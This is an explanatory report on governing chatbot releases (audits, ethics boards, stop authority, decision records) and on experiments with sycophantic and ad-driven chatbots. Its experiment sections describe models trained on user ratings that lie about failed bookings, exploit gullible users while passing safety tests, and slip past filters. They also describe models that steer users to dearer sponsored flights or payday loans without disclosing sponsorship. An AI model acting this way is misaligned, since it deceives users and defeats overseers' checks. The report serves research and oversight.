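Auditors' conclusions depend on what they can see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show how a safeguard is supposed to work. Auditors also need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow the procedures under pressure, and technical material such as logs and test results to find out whether automated safeguards work. Some technical material is dangerous to share, because a thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the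 trained model, could run it without any safeguards. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine such material in secure rooms or for a limited time. If the company still refuses access, they should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

Several of the proposed tests directly address commercial pressure. Auditors would look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent, and for documented cases in which the safety policy stopped or changed a release. If a company has made dozens of releases and can't produce one such case, its policy probably doesn't constrain it. Auditors would also check that the company released the same model it tested.

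The hardest problem is that companies update their models faster than they audit them. They usually audit high-risk areas once a year, whereas Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, and smaller chatbot updates come faster still. Gomez and colleagues suggest revising the audit plan during the year, monitoring some systems automatically, and doing rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review may finish after a newer update has replaced the one being reviewed, and more frequent audits would take safety staff away from safety work. Audits are therefore better at exposing a pattern of bad decisions than at preventing a single bad decision. Auditors also can't block a release in this design. They report a problem, recommend a remedy and check later whether management has carried it out.

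Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But this finding reflects managers' impressions at ordinary companies. The 2025 proposal also concentrates on catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons, so a chatbot company that adopted it would have to add flattery and emotional dependence to its list of risks before auditors would examine them.

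### Ethics boards and outside councils

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes boards of usually 10 to 20 people with technical, legal and ethical expertise. Such a board could advise the company's directors, review particular releases or commission outside tests, and would ideally report to the directors' risk committee. Its members may be employees or outsiders. Employees learn more about what the company is doing, but management can disband an internal board, and its members may worry about their careers when they oppose a profitable release. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they depend on information from the company, which can bury important facts in a long document.

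Google closed its outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the eight members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an 11-member board that met officially twice a year. The members' strongest power was probably to resign in public, as nine of them did in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

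When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board whose decisions bound a company. Meta funds the board several years ahead through a trust, so the company can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. However, the board rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether Meta may launch a product. Even a binding contract can't force a company to obey, because the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability for the breach.

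A council that meets a few times a year can influence policy, but it can't review a chatbot that changes every few weeks. Schuett and colleagues mention a permanent subcommittee for releases, which could work if its members had enough time and early access to test results. Without the power to stop a release, the subcommittee could still only give advice, as OpenAI's outside council on well-being does.

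### Launch gates and stop authority

An automatic launch gate has no human reviewers, so its governance depends on who can change its settings and what happens when a product fails. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three layers of tests for a commercial chat system. The written rule blocks a release if the pass rate in any layer is below 60%. In practice, only the first layer works as an automatic gate, while the other two produce reports for the staff who make the decision. Introducing a new system gradually in this way is sensible, but a company in a hurry could leave it half-finished for years.

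*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) uses the history of nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls to argue for binding vetoes. It concludes that recommendations and voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain people with strong motives, and that penalties work better when they are automatic. These precedents support binding vetoes in general, but they are weaker evidence for a veto inside a company. A researcher who defies an ethics board can lose funding and an exporter who breaks the rules can go to prison, while a chief executive who ignores an internal veto may face no formal penalty.

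*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed recent design. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action in time to change the outcome. These people and institutions must also answer for failing to use their power. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn or publish has no control, and neither does an executive who has full authority but hears about the problem too late.

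Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

The last question arises in a more ordinary way at a chatbot company, where updates may arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. Under the proposal, each company would publish how long a new system took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for which checks must be complete before the next step.

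An acceptable answer must name the person responsible for the decision, not just a committee or job title. It must give the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It must include a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a way to stop a release that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or state that neither has happened.

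Some companies would have to change their safety frameworks to meet the requirement to name a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, 90% for having a risk committee and 75% for its rules on when to go ahead, but zero for naming people responsible for each risk.

A supervisor, an independent team with the same access as employees, could halt very large training runs, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. The person with the power to halt this work would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

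Management might still capture the supervisor, for example by writing the triggers so narrowly that nothing meets them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays their pension. They acknowledge that regulators with real power don't always use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, yet it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

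For now, the paper asks companies only to publish their answers, leaving a supervisor to be established later by contract and eventually by law. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also lists 50 precedents, from football referees to the Roman veto, but describes them as illustrations rather than evidence that the designs will work for AI.

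### Records, objections and pay

A company could start keeping decision records without waiting for anyone else. The version in *Who Can Say No?* has five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who decided;
4. whether the company could still stop the action and undo it;
5. what happened afterwards.

The record includes the name of any executive who overrode a warning. The supervisor reads the full record, while the public sees a summary that omits challengers' names so that junior staff can object safely.

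*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes part of a completed decision record for an invented company, RobotCorp. It lists the head of product development as the decision-maker and faster product development as the purpose. The record exposes this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. It also addresses whether to keep paying for safety work on a product instead of whether to deploy it, a substitution the paper describes as typical of real companies. A company that does this needs another record for the release decision.

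Internal review can also become box-ticking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on companies passing decisions to AI agents, warns that formal approval by a human doesn't guarantee that a human made the decision. An executive might approve a summary that one AI system wrote of tests that another ran. Counting the decisions that changed after a challenge is a partial check, though staff could raise the count with trivial challenges.

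Staff may also fear that the named person will become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the record shows everyone's part in the decision, and that any later review should judge how the person decided, not how things turned out. Someone who made a reasonable choice could then use the record as a defence. They accept that this only reduces the problem, because people who feel too exposed choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A chatbot company might do the same by refusing every question about suicide.

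A record of challenges is useful only if people dare to make them. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. For AI companies, Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a protected contact for whistleblowers. If a manager threatened to fire an engineer who had found a severe flaw, the board could take the case to the directors or help the engineer find legal advice. The board would learn only what staff chose to report and would need their trust. Schuett and colleagues find the idea promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

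Rosenbacke and colleagues say that challengers' pay and promotion must not depend on the release going ahead, which fits the economic argument for separating safety work from growth targets. A fixed salary may not be enough if the challenger owns shares in the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose funding the supervisor through a pool that several companies pay into and an independent body runs. They take their standard of independence from NASA, where software that could endanger astronauts goes to a separate team with its own managers and budget.

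### The $60 million update under review

Suppose the $60 million update makes a chatbot warmer and more agreeable, and the company has adopted most of these designs. The update could get through review at the first step if nobody has listed emotional dependence as a harm. If someone has, staff test the new model for sycophancy and find it more sycophantic than the old one. If that test is a launch gate, they stop the update there, and the team only has to retrain the model. If staff only track the score, the update goes on to an A/B test.

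Suppose a company tests a chatbot update on 50,000 people. Approval and return visits rise, and no one in the trial has a crisis. The update would pass an ordinary test for harm but not a guardrail test, because the trial is too small to rule out that the update causes crises. The decision would therefore go to the risk staff.

The risk staff find that the product team's estimate of $50 million in harm depends on treating longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction, and they raise the estimate to $150 million. They can do this only if they see the underlying data. A one-page summary showing happier users and a $10 million surplus would give them little to challenge, and they would probably approve the release.

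The head of product now has an estimate that the update would do serious harm, and a rival is about to launch something similar. If the company expects to pay for half the harm, or $75 million a year, it would lose $15 million by releasing the update. But it would lose $30 million of business to the rival by holding the update back, so the head of product overrides the risk staff. An advisory board can object. If the company requires a decision record, the head of product must sign the override and give a reason. That might make some people reconsider, but nobody has measured how often it does.

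Someone with stop authority could hold the update back. The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* might not be able to, because the paper's list of triggers covers models above a certain level of capability, and this update makes the chatbot more agreeable but not more capable. A chatbot company would need to add personality changes to the list.

If the supervisor ordered a six-week review, the company would lose about $7 million in revenue and the public would avoid about $17 million in expected harm. But the same delay would prolong the harm if the update made the chatbot less flattering, so it makes sense to let staff restore an earlier, safer version without a full review.

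If nobody stops the update, the internal auditors may later find that the company released it over an unresolved objection. If they reach the case after three months, the update will already have caused about $37 million in expected harm. The company can go back to the old version, but it can't undo what has already happened to users.

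## Experiments on models trained or tuned to please

Researchers have tested both assumptions behind the invented $60 million update, that a more agreeable chatbot harms people and that they come back to it anyway. Some train a model to win an audience's approval and see how its answers change. Others give people either a flattering chatbot or a blunter one and compare the people's reactions.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings

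Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings the year before OpenAI added such a signal to GPT-4o. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained the chatbot towards its best-rated answers and away from its worst-rated ones, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

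Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. A booking assistant whose tool kept failing learned to lie to customers that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it.

The researchers had designed these simulated users to reward bad answers, so the result mostly shows how fast such ratings can undo earlier safety training. They then made the setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation opened with background on the user, which made the 2% seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the gullible users' harmful plans and still advised everyone else properly. It could win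 approval from both groups only by using the background to tell them apart. The same thing happened when the two groups' backgrounds differed in some way other than gullibility.

A model like this could pass many of the checks companies run before launch. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, because those tests contain few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour. An A/B test might also miss the behaviour, since 98% of users would have ordinary conversations.

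Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But when this filtered out the booking assistant's lies, the assistant learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

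Williams and colleagues ran no trials with real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they concede that some of their simulated ratings are unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. The simulation can't show how often a commercial chatbot would find and exploit such people.

### Training a model to win customers

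In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced ratings with competition. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers, each with a short biography, chose between them.

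El and Zou trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, in two ways. In the simpler method, the model learned to imitate whichever pitch most customers preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments on both pitches, which could teach it why one had won. Another AI model then checked the trained models' messages for harmful content.

The headline result is that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. The sales figure means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained version, when 50% would be a tie. The two numbers also come from different training methods. Matched results look like this:

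| Task | Model | Learned from | Contests won | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | choices | 56.3% | misleading pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | choices and comments | 55.9% | misleading pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Social media | Qwen | choices and comments | 57.5% | invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | choices and comments | 52.4% | invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

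The 14.0% rise in deception is therefore an increase of about three misleading pitches per thousand. Even that is doubtful, because the checking model assessed each set of pitches three times and the whole increase comes from one run. In the other two runs, it found the same rate of deception before and after training.

The social media result is more robust. Qwen's engagement rose by 7.5 percentage points, and its rate of "disinformation" nearly tripled (El and Zou report a 188.6% increase). But the test for disinformation checked only for numbers missing from the news story. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would have missed a false claim without numbers. Llama's disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter after the same training.

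Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populist campaign language still became more common on average. Invented figures in campaign statements did not become more common, and encouragement of dangerous acts became slightly rarer. Training for popularity can therefore make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

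The sales figures also suggest that a company that filtered out the misleading pitches would probably keep most of the extra sales. Three extra misleading pitches per thousand can't explain a gain of about six points in contests won, so most of the gain must have come from changes that the test did not count as deceptive. The booking assistant is a reason for caution, because a model trained against such a filter may find ways to mislead that the filter doesn't catch.

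El and Zou also showed real people 49 pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to what the simulation had predicted. This supports using simulated customers to predict which pitch will appeal. Real buyers, however, can look up a claim or return a disappointing product. A company that learned from returns as well as sales would have a reason to train its model differently.

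### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models took the user's side. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which were the majority for everyday advice.

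The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models cleared 51% of these posters. Random guessing would also have cleared about half, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the posters or judging poorly.

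The journal article reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans in advance. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read an AI reply that either supported or blamed them. The second repeated this with 801 people but told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. An earlier version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 participants.

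Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, fix the situation or change their behaviour. Support from the AI reduced this willingness by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10%, or about half a point, in the real ones. It also made people more certain that they were right, by 25% in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

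Participants still rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue that people like advice that confirms their good opinion of themselves and requires nothing of them. Many also mistook agreement for fairness. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest about as often as others described the critical one that way, and those who thought their chatbot was objective were swayed more. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not reduce the effect.

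These effects may partly reflect the decision to compare the flattering chatbot with a critical one. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such a product, and some participants may have preferred the flattering chatbot because the other one was unpleasant. The experiment included no neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

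### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

Two of the same researchers later worked on a study that dealt with the first problem, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The team built a neutral chatbot by having a second AI model remove praise and agreement from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or a flattering one. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the gap in the earlier study. It doesn't refute the earlier finding, because blaming someone and considering their view are different outcomes from willingness to apologise.

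Another kind of harm appeared over three weeks of use. Participants held 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, while another group used none. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no different. The effect is small, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

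Outside personal conflicts, an ordinary chatbot may do some good even though it flatters users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to their choice. The ordinary chatbot took the user's side, and 62% of its arguments supported the user's first inclination. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who used no chatbot. Its users also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the chatbot would push people further apart.

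The likely explanation is that even a slanted answer contains useful information, and that people who expect some flattery discount it. But there was a limit to how much they could discount. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their first inclination, 77% of its arguments supported that inclination, and almost all of the moderating effect disappeared. So an update that makes a chatbot more flattering can harm users by removing a benefit, even if they end up no worse off than they would be without it. A test that compares users only with non-users would miss that loss.

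### Would users leave a less flattering chatbot?

A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic needs to know how many customers it will lose. The 2026 experiments conflict on this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

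In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the extra-flattering chatbot a little less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy since 2024. If flattery always attracted users, companies competing for them would presumably have made their models more sycophantic.

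Both results could be right, since people with a personal problem may want to feel understood, while people deciding how to invest mainly want to choose well. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on a technical problem found the less sycophantic chatbot more engaging and thought they had improved more with it, though one participant considered it unreliable because it had correctly rejected their theory. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana found a similar split on Reddit, where constant praise irritated some users while others, often isolated or in distress, sought it out.

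Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic chatbot more so, and their results suggest that current products give people about as much flattery as they want. They did not test a less sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues did, and most people in their study preferred the flattery. A company therefore has little commercial reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic than it is today, but it could lose users by making it less so, especially those who use it for companionship or comfort.

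Preferences after a short chat don't show that anyone would leave a chatbot. In the three-week experiment, about 16% of chatbot users dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. That is mildly encouraging, but participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, which may have kept some from leaving. With roughly 340 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference smaller than about eight percentage points. A company would care about far smaller losses. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million subscribers left, OpenAI would lose about $96 million a year in revenue, even if all of them were on the $8-a-month plan.

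*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in real conversations, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, and over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This could give companies a commercial reason to encourage such messages, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also be the ones who prompt them, and a long session may not lead to a renewed subscription.

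None of these experiments changed the sycophancy of a commercial chatbot and followed its paying customers. The companies could do this with an A/B test, by giving some subscribers a less flattering version and comparing renewals. To detect a fall in monthly renewals from 90% to 89%, they would need about 15,000 subscribers in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's. The trial should last for months, because a blunter chatbot may annoy users at first, and they may value its advice later. It should also leave the chatbot's memory on. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, but users may find it harder to leave a commercial chatbot that remembers their worries, whether or not it flatters them.

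## Experiments on advertising inside chatbot answers

A company makes money slowly from a chatbot that flatters users, as they come back or renew their subscriptions. Advertisers pay for a click or a sale, so the company has a direct reason to care what its chatbot recommends.

OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 among adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches each ad to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, so someone asking for recipes may see an offer for a meal kit. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

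The same post set out the company's principles. The main one was that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to label every ad, keep it visually separate from the answer, and give advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not users' chats. It said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics during the test.

OpenAI announced on 31 August that its ad revenue had reached an annualised rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. By October, the company had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, its finance chief put the annualised rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized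 Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so it may not last.

### The argument over free access

OpenAI justifies ads by saying that the free and Go plans need expensive computing power that somebody has to pay for. Altman has argued that ads bring better AI to people who can't afford a more expensive subscription. This is a serious argument, since only about one in twelve weekly users subscribes. But ads cover little of the cost. Ad revenue of $3 billion a year would come to $750 million a quarter, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion.

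Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it builds and prices its models, resigned on the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished. Hitzig doesn't consider ads immoral and accepts that they can keep AI available to people who can't pay. But she says people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She worries that ads based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

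Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then dropped the votes and made private information public.

OpenAI's targets give some support to this fear. Ad revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year is about $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. For 2030, the company forecasts $100 billion from 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 each. Ad revenue per user would therefore have to grow roughly fifteenfold. Expanding to more countries and advertisers will supply part of that increase, but someone at the company will very likely propose using the answers to earn the rest.

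Hitzig offers three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge that subsidises access for everyone else, as American telephone companies help pay for rural service. A board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding power over which conversations the company may use for ads. Or users could place their data in a cooperative with a legal duty to them, like the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA. One company would find it hard to introduce the surcharge alone, since its business customers could move to a rival that didn't charge it. The board would cost much less, and it comes closest to the stop authority that OpenAI's principles lack.

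### What rival companies promise

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep ads out of its chatbot. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it advertised Claude with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and, as Hitzig points out, it supports far fewer users for free.

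Google and Microsoft both put ads beside AI-written text before OpenAI did. Google began placing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Microsoft's Bing chatbot carried ads by 2024, and its Copilot assistant used people's chat history to personalise them (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024, *GenAI Advertising*). Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Those ads appear outside the chat, but Meta still uses the chat as advertising data, which is the part of the business that troubles Hitzig most.

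### Persuading people to choose a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence of what a chatbot could do for advertisers. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

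The first of five groups used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each request, the chatbot received the five closest matches in the catalogue, one of them sponsored. In the second group, it put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. The fourth group got the same persuasion, plus a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each sponsored book. In the fifth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

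| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Switching from search to chat made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance. The rate at which people chose sponsored books more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly, so a company probably wouldn't need a special model to get this result.

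The chatbots persuaded people both by praising the sponsored book and by making the others sound less appealing. They almost never made things up, but they described the sponsored book with warm adjectives, matched it to what the person had said about themselves, and wrote 67 more words about it on average. They described its rivals flatly or added caveats. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this faint praise, but the researchers didn't vary the tactics separately, so they can't say which ones influenced the choice.

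With labels, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The fall was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also a little weak because the labelled group was recruited a few weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people who had seen both a warning and a label still chose a sponsored book.

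After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the products they thought the system was promoting. Each person's detection score was the share of those products that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. In the main persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but they were right about 80% of the products they named. The labelled group's score of 35.1% is harder to interpret, because someone who read the label and saw nothing unfair in it would report no bias and score zero.

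### Did people value what they chose?

Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a choice between keeping the book and taking $1 in cash. People who had been talked into a book they didn't want should have been happy to give it up. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. From this, the researchers conclude that the chatbots had really convinced the people they steered.

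A more mundane explanation fits the result equally well. The sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the request, so it was probably about as suitable as the other four, and swapping one for another made little difference to the reader. About two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, so most had no strong feelings about it. The result is therefore little evidence of what happens when the sponsored product is worse or much more expensive.

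The researchers then told all participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group. It fell by about 3 percentage points in the group whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups. About one in seven of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their minds, including in the group that had seen labels all along. A company that put ads in its chatbot's answers without telling users would risk a similar reaction if they found out, though most of these participants still kept their book.

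Tang and colleagues had earlier found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained undisclosed ads than when they contained none. The study's 179 participants used a chatbot with no ads, with ads woven into its answers, or with the same ads and a notice disclosing them. Even with this disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, participants called it manipulative and intrusive.

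### Dearer flights and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the sponsored option is plainly worse for the user, unlike a sponsored book that costs a few dollars and may be just as good as the alternatives. Twenty-three models acted as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, mentioned that the site earned a commission from certain airlines and encouraged the model to favour them, without requiring it. Each model had two suitable flights it could recommend, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

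Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is out of date, but the differences between models show how much this behavior depends on the way a company trains its model.

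When the user had already asked to book with a particular airline, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. They didn't misstate prices or flight times, but when they brought up such an alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which did well on most of the other tests, almost never disclosed it.

In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". It rarely is, so a model could follow the prompt without mentioning the lenders. Claude Opus 4.5 left them out of at least 99% of its replies. The other nine models in this test recommended them in 60% or more.

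Telling models in the system prompt to put customers first reduced sponsored recommendations for many of them but didn't end them. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini reacted contrary to the instruction and often recommended the more expensive flight more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. A company therefore can't treat such an instruction as a safeguard until it has tested its effect.

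### A request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues repeated these tests on ten openly available models, most of them small, and two older OpenAI models, and the main findings held up. The open models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 replies. The team counted a reply as promotion if it named one of the lenders or used a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it advised against them. They checked only 30 replies by hand for such mistakes, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent, but no plausible correction would make the promotion rates low.

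The flight figures are less exact than they look because they depend on which AI model classified the replies. The same replies gave a sponsored rate of 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the model. The team's first attempt, with a badly configured classifier, gave 4.7%. A regulator who wanted to limit sponsored recommendations would have to specify both the limit and the measuring method with equal care.

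The researchers then tried adding a short request to the user's message. The most effective one cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53.0% to zero among the OpenAI models. It worked better than anything the site operator could do in the same tests. On GPT-4o, a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

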